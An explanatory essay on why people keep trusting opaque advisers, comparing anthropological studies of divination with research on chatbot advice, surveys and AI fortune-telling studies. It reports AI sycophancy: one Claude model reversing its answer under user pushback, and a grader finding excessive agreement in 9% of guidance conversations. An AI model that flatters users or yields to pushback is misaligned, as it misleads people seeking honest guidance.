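# Why people keep trusting AI advice after seeing it fail: what the study of divination shows

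## What an oracle is, and how it resembles an AI adviser

Divination is the practice of trying to obtain hidden information, often about causes or the future, by methods that science does not regard as able to provide it. Diviners have used turtle shells, animal entrails, Tarot cards, palm lines and the movements of spiders. Anthropologists have studied how diviners and their clients reason for about a century, and more recently some scholars have compared divination with the use of conversational AI. In both cases, people seem to keep consulting an adviser whose workings they cannot inspect, even after it has plainly been wrong.

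### Two consultations

In 1937, the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how Zande people in central Africa investigated suspected adultery. As Sapiens' *The Age of Digital Divination* recounts, a diviner fed poison to a chicken, and an anxious husband or wife took its survival or death as the answer. The client could see the bird, the poison and the result, but not how a spouse's conduct could affect whether the chicken lived.

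A user of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had a smaller worry and asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, answered that the texts themselves were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The user could see even less than the Zande client, only the question and the reply. Yet anyone could notice Sonnet 4.6's fault without knowing anything about the texts, because two conflicting answers to the same question cannot both be right. Anthropic's researchers had only transcripts, so they could not tell what users did afterwards.

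Advisers often keep their clients even after a visible error. A key puzzle in *Divination* (Hong, 2025) is why people keep using methods that, according to modern science, do not give accurate information. Chatbots do give accurate information much of the time, so trust in them needs less explanation. The narrower puzzle with AI is why people's trust does not fall on the kinds of question that chatbots keep getting wrong.

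### What counts as divination

Dictionaries usually define divination by its "supernatural" or "magical" means. Hong shows that this is awkward because many societies draw no line between the natural and the supernatural. Evans-Pritchard, for example, wrote that witchcraft was an ordinary event for the Zande. The line has to come from the observer's science, and Hong draws it in two places.

Divination in the narrow sense is communication with gods, spirits or dead ancestors, either through a person whom the deity inspires or through signs that a specialist interprets. This excludes the I Ching, tarot and palm reading, which don't require a god. Hong's broad sense includes them because it covers any cultural practice that is used to obtain information and looks implausible by contemporary scientific standards. The broad sense is more suitable for a comparison with machines, since chatbots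 don't involve a god either.

"Implausible" here means that no known mechanism could link the sign to the outcome, not just that the method has a poor record. Hong illustrates this with ways of predicting a baby's sex. A Chinese method that calculates the sex from the mother's age and the month of conception counts as divination, while ultrasound does not. Guessing from the mother's food cravings does no better than chance, but Hong does not count it as divination, because a biological link is at least conceivable.

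By this test, most of what people ask a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) is not divination, because the answers have an intelligible source. Answers about tax law, for example, draw on what people have written about tax law. Asking a chatbot for a tarot reading is still divination, because no mechanism links the cards to the user's future, whether a person or a chatbot does the reading. Hong notes that anthropologists sometimes call genetic testing and algorithmic prediction "divination" too, usually as a criticism.

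### Oracles and other opaque advisers

An oracle is a person, object or procedure that people consult for answers, though they cannot inspect how it arrives at them. The best known was the priestess at Delphi in ancient Greece, who entered a trance to convey answers from the god Apollo. *The GPT Oracle* (Fortune, 2026), by the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari, describes the Ram Shalaka, an oracle that draws on a 16th-century Hindu scripture. The user puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting rule leads from there to a verse. Although anyone can check the counting, nobody can check why that verse should answer the user's question.

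An oracle is one kind of opaque adviser, a source of advice, human or machine, whose users cannot check how it reached its answer. Chatbots are opaque advisers too, and so are radiologists, since few patients could follow their reasoning. Many opaque advisers still give accurate advice.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses "oracle" to describe a way of asking. It separates personal questions where the user wants a verdict from those where the user wants help reaching one. In this sense, a user who asks "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" treats the model as an oracle, but one who asks how different people might see the same boundary does not. In the older sense, the model is an oracle in both cases, because the user can't inspect how it reached either answer.

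### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief or expectation that an adviser's answers are good enough to act on. Reliance is acting on advice, whatever one believes about its source. The two usually go together, but not always. A social worker who doubts a computer's risk score, but visits the family because office rules require it, is relying on the score without trusting it. A man can also trust a card reading that he should resign, but lose his nerve and stay in his job. People can also consult an adviser without trusting it or relying on it. In a comment on CASTAC's *On Algorithmic Divination*, an anthropology blog essay, the anthropologist David Zeitlyn points out that a consultation sometimes helps clients see what they want even if they do not follow the advice.

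Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often the adviser is right about the kind of question being asked. Someone with calibrated trust might immediately accept a chatbot's correction to a spreadsheet formula but treat its explanation of their sister's motives as a guess.

Overreliance is following advice that is wrong when one's own judgment or another available source would have done better. A person who follows bad medical advice with nobody better to ask has therefore not over-relied. Some people are in that position. Anthropic found users telling Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. Cheng and colleagues observe that research on overreliance has mostly kept to tasks such as coding or factual questions, where a correct answer exists. It is harder to say whether advice is wrong when the question is whether to leave a partner, because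 there is no established correct answer to check it against.

### How many people ask AI for advice

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 42% of adults used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Four in ten adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Adults under 30 used chatbots more than older adults did, but were more pessimistic about AI's effect.

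Fortune ran Keane and Tewari's article under a headline saying that one in ten Americans were reviving "the pagan practice of prophecy". Pew's 10% figure covers people who said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Its list of uses did not include prophecy or foretelling the future, and most of these people may never have asked a chatbot what would happen next.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from a large sample of actual conversations. Keane and Tewari put the sample at 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts it at 1.5 million. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% of messages were "asking", meaning that the user sought advice or information,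 40% gave the model a task, and 11% expressed something. At most 49% of messages sought advice, because "asking" also includes factual questions, such as what the capital of Peru is.

Anthropic used a much narrower definition, counting only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. These made up roughly 6% of a sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. The difference between 49% and 6% comes largely from the definitions, so anyone who quotes either figure should include its definition.

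Cheng and colleagues collected 140,834 messages that 52 American users had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Among personal, subjective questions, the odds that a given user asked for a verdict rather than help in thinking rose by about 40% a year. But requests for verdicts stayed flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the models to ghost-write fewer personal messages. The users were not typical, since the researchers had recruited people who regularly used AI for personal matters.

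In the same study, the donors ranked the ways in which they used AI before seeing an analysis of their own logs. They ranked asking the model to make a decision third, although it was the most common use in the logs. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of request. If Pew's respondents misjudge their use in the same way, the survey figures for advice may be too low.

### Who has made the comparison

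Alan Turing introduced the word "oracle" to the theory of computing in his 1938 doctoral work, using it for an imagined device that gives answers no mechanical procedure can reach. *The Smart Machine and the ‘Almost Said’*, TORCH's announcement of an Oxford talk, traces the association of divination with computing back at least that far. But Turing's oracle was a mathematical concept and involved no claim about how people treat machines.

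That claim became hard to avoid in 2021, when researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington opened Ask Delphi, a website that returned moral judgments on any situation a visitor typed in. It received 3 million queries in a few weeks. The designers said they had not meant it as a moral authority and worried that users might take it for one. The technology site The Verge argued that the name invited people to see an inscrutable source of superior knowledge. The number of queries doesn't show who was right, because many visitors may have typed in a dilemma just to see what the machine would do.

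Keane has taken the concern about authority furthest. With the legal scholar Scott Shapiro, he coined the word "godbots" for chatbots that dispense moral and religious advice, some of them in the voice of Jesus or Krishna. In *Deus ex machina*, Keane and Shapiro (2023) group the Delphi app with these chatbots. They concluded that such programs should present some of their evidence and give probabilities instead of absolutes, so that users can see the human material behind the answer. In the 2026 article, Keane and Tewari add that even the designers of AI systems cannot see how the systems produce an answer, and argue that this opacity is part of why people grant the systems authority.

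Other anthropologists focus less on authority than on responsibility. In the CASTAC essay, Carlson, Wilenius and Corliss say that algorithms are tools of divination. They draw on the example of a hunter who burns a caribou's shoulder blade and reads the cracks as a map. No one has then personally chosen where to hunt, so no one is to blame if the hunt fails. They borrow the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's term *ostensive detachment*, which means visibly demonstrating that the diviner is not the author of the answer, and argue that a "black box" algorithm serves the same purpose. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, makes a related argument about a British local authority that bought software to combine official records about parents into a risk profile for each child. How far the profiles should inform or replace social workers' decisions remained in dispute.

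The CASTAC essay also claims that accuracy is not the point of divination. Hong disagrees, arguing that divination is what it appears to be, a way of getting information, usually for a decision. The essay's best example supports Hong. At a conference in September 2023, Wilenius watched a team of programmers consult ChatGPT, much as they might a senior colleague, while they converted code from Python to PHP. The programmers wanted code that ran, so the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice mattered to them.

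### Where the likeness holds and where it ends

AI advisers closely resemble oracles in several ways. People bring both kinds of adviser questions they lack the knowledge or nerve to answer themselves, such as whether to quit a job or whether a relationship is right. They cannot follow how the adviser reaches its answer. They also have trouble checking its record for themselves. The anthropologist Matthew Gwynfryn Thomas notes in the Sapiens essay that people tend to learn from others how well a divination works.

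Two other supposed likenesses, conviction and detachment, are weaker. Carlson, Wilenius and Corliss write that ChatGPT, like a properly performed oracle, never fails to pronounce with conviction. Chatbots often do, but not always. When a user asked Anthropic's model Mythos Preview to estimate their intelligence from a piece of writing, it declined, citing too little information. A chatbot may also look as detached as dice, but Anthropic's automatic grader found sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships.

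Cheng and colleagues list three ways in which chatbots differ from traditional oracles: this lack of indifference, ease, and precision. Greeks traveled far to Delphi for an ambiguous reply that they had to interpret, whereas a chatbot user types one sentence and gets a specific, confident answer. Thomas adds scale as another difference, since a mistaken diviner harms a family and a biased policing algorithm can harm a whole population.

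The largest difference is in accuracy. An AI system's answers are often right, and right for reasons connected with the question, whereas the chicken's death depends on the poison and the bird. As an invented example, suppose that one suspected spouse in ten has been unfaithful, that the poison kills half the birds whatever the spouse did, and that a death means guilt. In 1,000 consultations, the oracle would declare 500 spouses guilty, and 50 of them would be. That is one in ten, the same proportion as among all the suspects, so the verdicts carry no information. The oracle would still be right 500 times, because it would also clear 450 innocent spouses, and its clients could point to many successes.

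ChatGPT's advice on PHP differs from the chicken oracle's answers because it draws on a large body of PHP that people wrote and used, and a change in the problem tends to change the answer in a relevant way. Thomas objects that much of AI finds correlations and has no causal model of the world. This is a fair concern when a case is unlike those in the training data, or when the data were biased. But the chicken oracle lacks even a correlation with past outcomes, and anyone with new cases can test whether the AI's correlation holds.

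How strong the connection is depends on the question. When a user asks whether their partner will stay, the model has general writing about couples and the user's side of the story, but nothing from the partner. A user who has seen it fix a program has learned very little about how well it judges a relationship.

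## Why people consult oracles and why the answers persuade

Someone who pays a diviner, like someone who asks a chatbot for advice, seems to want a correct answer to a question that matters to them. Many anthropologists disagree and explain divination by its other effects, such as settling quarrels, supporting rulers and calming worried people. If they are right, it is not very surprising that clients return after a wrong answer, because it can still settle a quarrel. Their loyalty is harder to explain if they want accurate information.

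### What clients want

*The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) argues that people use divination as they use other tools for finding things out. They turn to it for important decisions, often at considerable cost, and take care to check the answers. In the 1950s, for example, the Tiv of Nigeria accepted an answer only when at least four signs from a divining chain agreed. Ancient Greek generals kept repeating a divination even after they had the answer they wanted. Lisa Raphals, who compared Greek and Chinese practice, notes that a general who only wanted to raise morale would have stopped at the first good omen.

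The Zande chicken oracle included a check, which Hong takes from Evans-Pritchard. If a bird died, indicating that a suspect was guilty, the questioner gave poison to a second bird and asked the oracle to spare it if the first verdict was true. Poison that killed every bird or none would fail this test. The check suggests that people cared about accuracy, but it could not show whether the birds' deaths had anything to do with the alleged adultery. If each bird had an even chance of dying, a quarter of all suspects would receive a confirmed guilty verdict, whatever they had done.

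Other anthropologists can point to many cases where rulers used divination for a different purpose, to strengthen their position. In 7 BCE, a report reached the Chinese court that Mars stood close to the star Antares, a terrible omen for a ruler, and the emperor forced his chancellor to take responsibility by killing himself. Modern calculations show that Mars could not have been there that year, so someone had made the omen up. Hong and Henrich accept such cases, but reply that a false omen is useful only if the audience believes in omens. Soldiers in a modern army would not fight harder because their commander had inspected a goat's entrails. Political use therefore does not explain why so many people believed in omens in the first place.

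Divination can also settle disputes. Victor Turner, who studied the Ndembu of Zambia, described diviners who questioned their clients, identified the tensions in the group, and reached a verdict that most of those present could accept. George Park made a similar point about choosing where to build a house. The choice may mean moving away from relatives, who are less likely to take offence if a diviner chose the site.

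The reply about belief is weaker here. Relatives might accept a diviner's verdict because it favors nobody, just as football captains accept a coin toss although neither thinks it shows who deserves to kick off. However, a coin toss suits questions that have no correct answer in advance. Among the Shona of Zimbabwe, a woman whom a diviner found guilty of causing a death could lose her marriage and home. She sometimes demanded a second diviner, who might clear her. She may just have wanted another chance, but her neighbors would have had little reason to allow it unless they thought the first diviner could be wrong.

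A third explanation goes back to Bronisław Malinowski, who thought people turned to magic when their practical knowledge was not enough, and that it kept up their confidence. Turner likewise thought that diviners restored some order to lives full of disease, drought and hunger. Clients surely go home relieved at times. But Hong and Henrich, in *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, found that consultations could also cause anxiety. Many of their Nuosu friends in southwest China were reluctant to see a diviner because they feared bad news, much as some people put off a medical test. Some market diviners told clients, unasked, the age at which they would die. Clients knew that diviners might soften bad news, and some told them not to hide anything, which someone who only wanted comfort would not do.

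A rainmaker who refuses to perform his ceremony in the dry season may still believe that it causes rain, just as a farmer who refuses to sow in winter still believes that sowing produces crops. Scholars who treat ritual as symbolic interpret such a refusal differently. They say that a ritual expresses something and was never meant to produce the result it seems to aim at. Their favorite example is a rainmaker who, when asked to perform his ceremony in the dry season, replied that only a fool would do so. They argue that if he thought the ceremony caused rain, he should have performed it then. Hong and Henrich suspect that later writers misread the original report of his reply.

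The anthropologist Martin Holbraad makes a more radical objection. If divination is a technique for getting information about the world, he writes, "it is an astonishingly bad one". He thinks anthropologists should be slow to conclude that so many people have made so large a mistake. His *Truth beyond doubt* describes practitioners of Ifá, a form of divination, in Havana, who say that the truths their oracles give cannot be doubted. This claim would be absurd if truth meant matching the facts, because any statement about the facts might be false. Holbraad proposes that for these diviners truth is an event in which the meanings of an oracle and the course of a client's life meet. For example, an oracle might tell a woman that she is under a certain deity's protection, and she might begin to live accordingly. The verdict would then have changed what it describes, so asking whether it was accurate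 beforehand may miss its point.

This seems a fair description of some verdicts, but not of a verdict that a chicken will cure a fever, which the patient can compare with what happens. Holbraad was replying to Matthews's *Reduction, generation, and truth*, which distinguishes two ways of interpreting signs. Ifá diviners use intuitive associations to make a result relevant to the client, whereas practitioners of a Chinese method called six lines prediction apply fixed rules and leave little to intuition. Both end with specific statements about the client's situation, and Matthews argues that anthropologists should take seriously the diviners' claim that these statements describe the world. Bråten, who criticizes Holbraad's book on Ifá, wants to study how truth and doubt are related instead of starting from truths beyond doubt. Zeitlyn (2021), in *Divination and Ontologies*, adds that divination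 techniques travel around the world, so it makes little sense to tie each one to a single view of reality.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing people's motives for consulting a diviner with the effects that lead a society to keep its diviners. A sick man may go to learn which ghost is troubling him and come home calmer. The effects that Turner and Malinowski described could help divination survive even if every client wanted an accurate answer.

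The questions people ask also matter. Boyer says in *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion* that people consult diviners more often about the present than the future, for example to find out whether a spouse is unfaithful or whether someone is using witchcraft against them. In the Central African village where Boyer worked, sick people accepted that something in their bodies was not working and had seen Western-style physicians, but they still wanted to know why it had happened to them and why now. Physicians have no answer to that, so diviners face little competition from a better source.

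### Fieldwork among the Wa, Yi and Nuosu

Hong and Henrich's 2021 paper draws on four months of fieldwork among the Wa of Yunnan and the Yi of Sichuan, farming peoples in southwest China who have access to hospitals but keep much of their traditional culture. Of 76 villagers they interviewed, 96% believed that some diviners were better than others, and the villagers always showed concern about how accurate a diviner was. They also thought it acceptable to get a second opinion. The researchers counted 16 people's answers on this point, and all 16 compared seeing several diviners to seeing several doctors.

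The researchers also asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works. The average answer was 64%, and the most common was about three quarters. Answers varied widely, with 83% of the adults giving a figure above one half and 9% saying it never works. Neither schooling nor age predicted a person's answer. Because the question covered magic as well as divination, the 64% doesn't estimate how often diviners diagnose correctly. Someone who recovered after a sacrifice could count that as a success, even if the illness would have passed anyway. Hong and Henrich think the true level of belief may be higher, because villagers may have wanted to seem skeptical in front of an outsider from the United States.

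These villagers expected diviners to be wrong some of the time, as doctors are, and did not regard divination as a different kind of truth from a doctor's. This is good evidence about what sick people in these communities want, but weaker evidence about kings or Ifá initiates in Havana.

Hong and Henrich's later study, based on fieldwork between 2019 and 2022, is about the Nuosu, the largest branch of the Yi. The usual way to diagnose an illness is to rub an egg over the patient's body, drop the yolk into a bowl of water, and read the bubbles. The diviner then names the ghost responsible, normally a dead relative, and recommends an animal to sacrifice. A neighbor may do the reading for free, and a diviner at a market charges two or three dollars, but a sheep or goat for the sacrifice can cost as much as $500. Before paying that much, a family can have the diviner check the recommendation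 by burning grass on a sheep's shoulder blade and reading the cracks.

Diviners make some claims that clients can check, such as that they have a headache, alongside others that they can't, such as that a dead uncle has become a ghost. In 17 of the 23 egg readings the researchers recorded, the diviner named symptoms, about two per session on average, and clients confirmed 46% of them. In 10 of 12 market sessions, diviners also described details of the client's family or home, with a success rate of 55%. Neither figure shows any special ability, because many of the guesses would fit almost anyone, and clients may have been reluctant to contradict a diviner in front of onlookers.

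Clients nevertheless used these guesses to choose between diviners, and it was acceptable to follow whichever one had described the symptoms best. A diviner who correctly guessed that a client had a headache was therefore also trusted to name the ghost causing it. A user who trusts a chatbot about their marriage because it once fixed their code makes a similar inference.

Some clients realized that diviners were guessing. A 24-year-old man pointed out that a diviner could hardly go wrong by saying that there were red or white clothes in the house. "Who doesn't have red clothes!" he said. He thought diviners might be sharing tricks with one another, or might have come to believe in their own tricks. Most Nuosu suspicion, however, was of particular diviners rather than the method. Complaints about frauds often came from diviners, because frauds gave the whole profession a bad name.

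### How detachment makes an answer believable

Before acting on what someone tells them, people want to know whether the speaker is competent and honest. Good guesses about headaches suggest competence. Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, focuses mainly on honesty, and argues that ostensive detachment, by showing that the answer is not the diviner's own, makes people think that nobody's interests have shaped it.

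A Nuosu ritual shows how this works. The Nuosu believe that the cremated remains of relatives, such as teeth or fingernails, can return to a house, hide under the floor and make the family ill. The diviner calls on a helping spirit, then throws a knife or bowl toward a spot or points to it with a long pole. The family and neighbors dig there and sift through the dirt while the diviner stays away, sometimes using an electric drill to get through a concrete floor. Many diviners openly say that they point from a distance so that nobody can accuse them of planting a bone.

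The family first learns that the diviner could not have planted the object. They infer that the find is genuine and does not merely serve the diviner's wish for a fee or a good name. This removes their usual reason for doubting a paid expert, so they believe the diagnosis more readily than they would have believed the diviner's word alone. The diggers usually find charcoal, which is not surprising in houses where people used to cook over fires on the ground. The Nuosu know this, and are more impressed by a diviner who locates human remains.

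The demonstration rules out only one kind of cheating, since the diviner still chose where to dig, and a random procedure rules out more. In Nuosu twig divination, the questioner carves curls of wood along a stick, cuts off two without deliberately choosing which, and checks whether the number left in each section is odd or even. The Nuosu say that the method fails if someone picks the curls to get a favorable answer. The anthropologist Emily Ahern called such a step a "randomizing device", because it assures onlookers that no one has improperly influenced the result.

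Detachment helps most when the answer could hurt someone. If a neighbor says that a man's aunt has bewitched him, the man may wonder what the neighbor has against her. He has no such reason to distrust a pattern of cracks in a bone. The Gisu of Uganda tend to consult diviners who live too far away to have heard the local gossip. Such a diviner has no side in the quarrel, and a correct guess is more impressive from someone who could not have known the facts.

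An impartial source can still be uninformative. A statement is evidence for a claim only if a person is more likely to hear it when the claim is true than when it is false. The neighbor's accusation is therefore worthless as evidence if he would have accused the aunt anyway, and so is a throw of dice, because the dice would have fallen the same way whatever she had done. Ostensive detachment removes bias like the neighbor's, but it doesn't make the answer depend on the truth, and the answer can't depend on the truth if the procedure is truly random.

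Clients need some further belief to connect the sign with the facts. They may think a spirit guides the dice, or that everything in the world is connected. An ancient Babylonian manual for diviners taught that signs in the sky and on earth belong together because sky and earth are related. For people who hold such beliefs, randomness is an advantage because it keeps human influence out of a process they already think carries information. The method's reputation also helps persuade clients. The I Ching owes some of its authority to its supposed great age, and some modern diviners call their craft a science.

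### Verdicts that a group can accept

Boyer also asks why small communities so often require divination for decisions that affect everyone, such as who is responsible for a misfortune. Any answer will help some people and harm others. Most would rather agree on one version of events than keep quarreling, but nobody wants to give in to a rival. A verdict with no human author gives them a focal point, an option that each person expects the others to accept. Almost everyone except the person it blames loses little by accepting it.

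This brings the two sides of the earlier dispute closer together. The group gets a settlement, as Turner said, but partly because people think the verdict is more than one party's opinion. In *Truth-making institutions*, Mercier and Boyer (2021) extend the idea to oaths, ordeals, judicial torture and trial by jury, which all establish an official version of what happened. They explain these institutions by two human capacities. One is epistemic vigilance, the mental processes people use to judge the quality of what others tell them. The other is the ability to recruit allies, which allows individuals, such as accusers, to use an impartial procedure for their own ends.

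Sapiens compares a judge who consults a computer about bail with one who consults a chicken about adultery. Boyer's second explanation fits courts well, because the parties want different outcomes and someone has to decide. Boyer sees similar behavior in politicians who say they are "following the science", as though science were an oracle and the decision were not theirs. The explanation is harder to apply to a woman who privately asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, since she has no opponent to reach agreement with. It might apply if she showed the reply to her husband to end an argument.

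### Whether hidden workings give AI its authority

In their Fortune article, Keane and Tewari compare the opacity of AI with the use of chance in older oracles. A Christian seeking guidance might open the Bible at random and read the passage as an answer. Nobody can explain how chance is linked to the answer, and Keane and Tewari argue that this makes the source seem disinterested and in touch with something beyond human limits. They think AI systems gain authority in the same way. Their argument rests on historical parallels, not an experiment.

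An oracle combines neutrality and mystery, but a source of advice can have one without the other. Some people who ask a chatbot for a reading like it because it seems neutral, while others complain that it lacks mystery. The first group make the inference that Boyer describes, although with much less evidence. The Nuosu family watches the diviner stay away from the dirt, whereas a chatbot user sees nothing that rules out interference. The company that trained the model has interests of its own, as Keane warns elsewhere, and the model may give the answer the user wants to hear. Users who assume that a machine is neutral are relying on something nobody has demonstrated.

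The Chinese fieldwork gives some reason to doubt that people respect an answer because its workings are hidden. Many villagers in Hong and Henrich's first study clearly preferred modern medicine, partly because it worked and partly because doctors could "literally" see inside the body with CT scans. The villagers could not have explained how a scanner works, but it impressed them because it made the illness visible. Nuosu diviners also gained credibility by letting people watch.

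There is better evidence that reputation persuades clients. Nuosu egg diviners all read bubbles in a bowl, and their readings are about equally opaque to clients. Opacity therefore cannot explain why famous diviners attract more clients than mediocre ones and sometimes charge far more. The difference comes largely from recommendations and stories of past success. Chatbots also have reputations, and most users have seen them answer some questions correctly. This may be enough to explain why people defer to them, whether or not the chatbots seem mysterious.

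Keane also offers a different explanation in the University of Michigan interview *Worshiping at the altar of AI*. He says that people tend to attribute intentions and deep thoughts to things that use language as humans do. On this account, a chatbot persuades because it writes like a thoughtful person, and it might persuade even if everyone could see how it worked. But Keane's own examples include Fitbit and Spotify's recommendations, which involve little or no conversation, and the chickens used in divination don't use language either. Fluency may strengthen an adviser's authority, but people evidently can grant authority to advisers that lack it.

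These observations don't show how much each factor contributes to trust in a chatbot, because popular chatbots are opaque, fluent and well known all at once. To separate the factors, researchers could give everyone the same advice, some of it wrong, while independently varying whether people see how the system reached it, whether the wording is polished or clumsy, and whether the system has a good or a poor record on similar questions. If hidden workings create authority, people should follow the advice less often once they can see where it came from, even with the same wording and record. Explanations would need to be short and plain, since a long, well-written one would add fluency as well as openness. Comparing a conversation with bare hints would test another part of the effect of fluency.

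Opacity could protect trust that began with a good reputation or a few correct answers, even if it creates no authority itself. Users may stop trusting a chatbot's advice at once if they can see that it was based on a single forum post. Otherwise they can judge the advice only by its outcome, which may take years to become clear when the question is whether to leave a partner.

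## How readings are fitted to a life, and what asking again does

Clients usually judge a reading right away by comparing it with what they already know about themselves, like the Nuosu who judged diviners by their guesses about symptoms. But some descriptions fit nearly everyone, and people tend to accept them as accurate accounts of themselves. This is called the Barnum effect. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in 1949 by giving every student in a class the same personality sketch, which most of them thought described them well.

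Much of a reading's apparent accuracy comes from the client, who matches it to facts about their own life. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, studied 23,340 comments on the social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) about fortune-telling with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. One commenter had asked about a future career, and DeepSeek listed jobs in finance and suggested exploring social media. The commenter judged this forecast by their present life, calling it very accurate because they were already studying financial management and handling new media for the student council.

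A 24-year-old lawyer told the researchers about her boyfriend, who drew tarot cards and asked DeepSeek whether he had picked up a traffic violation that day. Sometimes the answer was that he was fine, sometimes that a ticket was certain, and sometimes that the police might have spotted him but were too lazy to write one. She found the readings "incredibly accurate". Two of the three answers fit any day without a ticket, and he could not find out whether an officer had seen him.

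Li and colleagues argue that selective attention also makes readings seem to fit, because users remember the details that match, such as a correct mention of changing schools in fourth grade, and forget the misses or find reasons for them. About 43% of the comments expressed belief in the readings and 18% disbelief, while the rest were neutral or unclear. These shares don't measure how often the readings were right, because enthusiasts are more likely to comment and people post successes more readily than failures.

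### One reading, phrase by phrase

A reading needs very little content to seem personal. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, gave people a short prediction after they had played an investment game, and told them that it came from an AI. Its main phrases were these:

- "your clicks, likes, and digital whispers". The players had just clicked their way through ten rounds, so the phrase seems to refer to real evidence about them. It does not mention a single thing that any of them did.
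- "more likely to make rational investment decisions". There is no indication of whom the player is being compared with, so each player can choose, perhaps a brother who lost his savings on a tip.
- "based on reason rather than emotion". A player who moved money out of risky investments after a gloomy market forecast can remember being prudent. One who left it there can remember staying calm.
- "especially when it comes to decisions about money". The narrower topic makes the description sound personal, but everyone in the experiment had just made decisions about money.
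- "higher-than-average performance in the long run". This is the only forecast, and it has no date and no stated average. A player whose investments do badly for ten years can conclude that the long run has not arrived yet.

Other players received an unflattering version, which described their decisions as "often impulsive, swayed by emotions". The player who moved the money could remember panicking, and the one who left it could remember clinging to hope, so both versions fit both players.

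### The MIT study of belief in predictions

Lee and colleagues tested whether people who believe astrological predictions also tend to believe AI predictions. Their 238 participants gave the time and place of their birth, took a short personality test, and invested $10,000 of play money. The researchers told them that astrology, personality analysis and AI would each use this information to produce a personal prediction.

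The researchers had written the predictions in advance, with some variations by ChatGPT, and nothing a participant did affected them. Half the participants, chosen at random, received three flattering predictions, and the other half received three unflattering ones. All participants rated each prediction's validity, reliability, usefulness and personalization on seven-point scales, and learned afterwards that the predictions were fake.

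The flattering AI prediction scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity in the study's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree. The astrological version scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality version scored about the same as the AI one. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower than flattering ones. Participants received versions at random, so this is good evidence that the flattering content itself made people more willing to believe. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) reports the same preference on all four ratings, but its data come from the same 238 people, so it is not separate confirmation.

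The study's main result is that participants who rated the astrological or personality prediction higher also tended to rate the AI prediction higher. Each extra point for the astrological prediction went with 0.31 more points for the AI prediction, and each extra point for the personality prediction went with 0.46 more. These are regression coefficients that control for the other rating, age, education, attitude to AI and several other characteristics.

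Lee and colleagues interpret this as "rational superstition", meaning that people trust AI through intuition more than critical evaluation. However, a correlation cannot show that superstition causes trust in AI, and this one has a simpler explanation. The three predictions had different openings but the same central sentences, so a participant who really invested calmly had good reason to agree with all three, whatever they thought of astrology. Participants who rate everything highly would also produce this pattern.

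The participants' answers to separate questions about psychics, spirits and bad luck are more useful, because those questions did not repeat the predictions. People with stronger paranormal beliefs found the AI prediction more valid, but the difference was modest. Those who scored 20 points higher on the belief scale, which ran from 15 to 95, rated the prediction about 0.4 points more valid on average. Even this difference may come from participants believing what the researchers told them rather than from superstition about AI, since software could plausibly learn something about investors from their moves.

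### Five motives, and asking until satisfied

Outside a laboratory, a client who dislikes a reading can ask for another. For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in China who had used generative AI for divination. They also collected 1,842 posts and comment threads from RedNote, WeChat and the fortune-telling app Cece between March 4 and 25, 2025.

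Participants had five motives for consulting the AI, and how readily they accepted its readings depended on the motive. People who wanted entertainment enjoyed the readings without taking them seriously. Those who wanted comfort were particularly receptive, and cared more about reassurance than accuracy. For small decisions, such as choosing a lucky food for the day, people played along with the answer. For major decisions, they were cautious and treated the answer as one more perspective. Those who wanted to learn how AI compares with a human fortune-teller were generally skeptical. The same person could have several motives. One participant vented to the AI when frustrated and also used it to decide what to wear.

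Some participants repeated a question until they liked the answer. A 52-year-old business owner said, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." A woman who used Cece said she might recalculate if a reading seemed slightly off, and another asked the same question until the answer felt "right". These last two may have wanted a reading that fit their situation, not necessarily good news. The two motives are hard to separate, because people in the MIT study judged flattering predictions more accurate.

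Ling and colleagues did not measure how common this habit is. Only six of their 22 participants used AI divination at least weekly, while 13 used it one to three times a month and three had tried it once. Most were young and educated, and the researchers relied largely on participants' memories because many had not kept their conversations. The interviews show that some people ask until satisfied, but they provide little evidence about regular users or the effects of doing this for years.

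Other people repeat a question to test the AI. Li and colleagues found Xiaohongshu users who entered the same birth data in separate DeepSeek chats and lost faith when the results differed. "Not accurate, three tries, three different answers," one wrote.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If a chatbot gives a welcome answer 40% of the time, whatever the truth, and each answer is independent, the chance of five unwelcome answers in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A user willing to ask up to five times therefore has about a 92% chance of getting a welcome answer.

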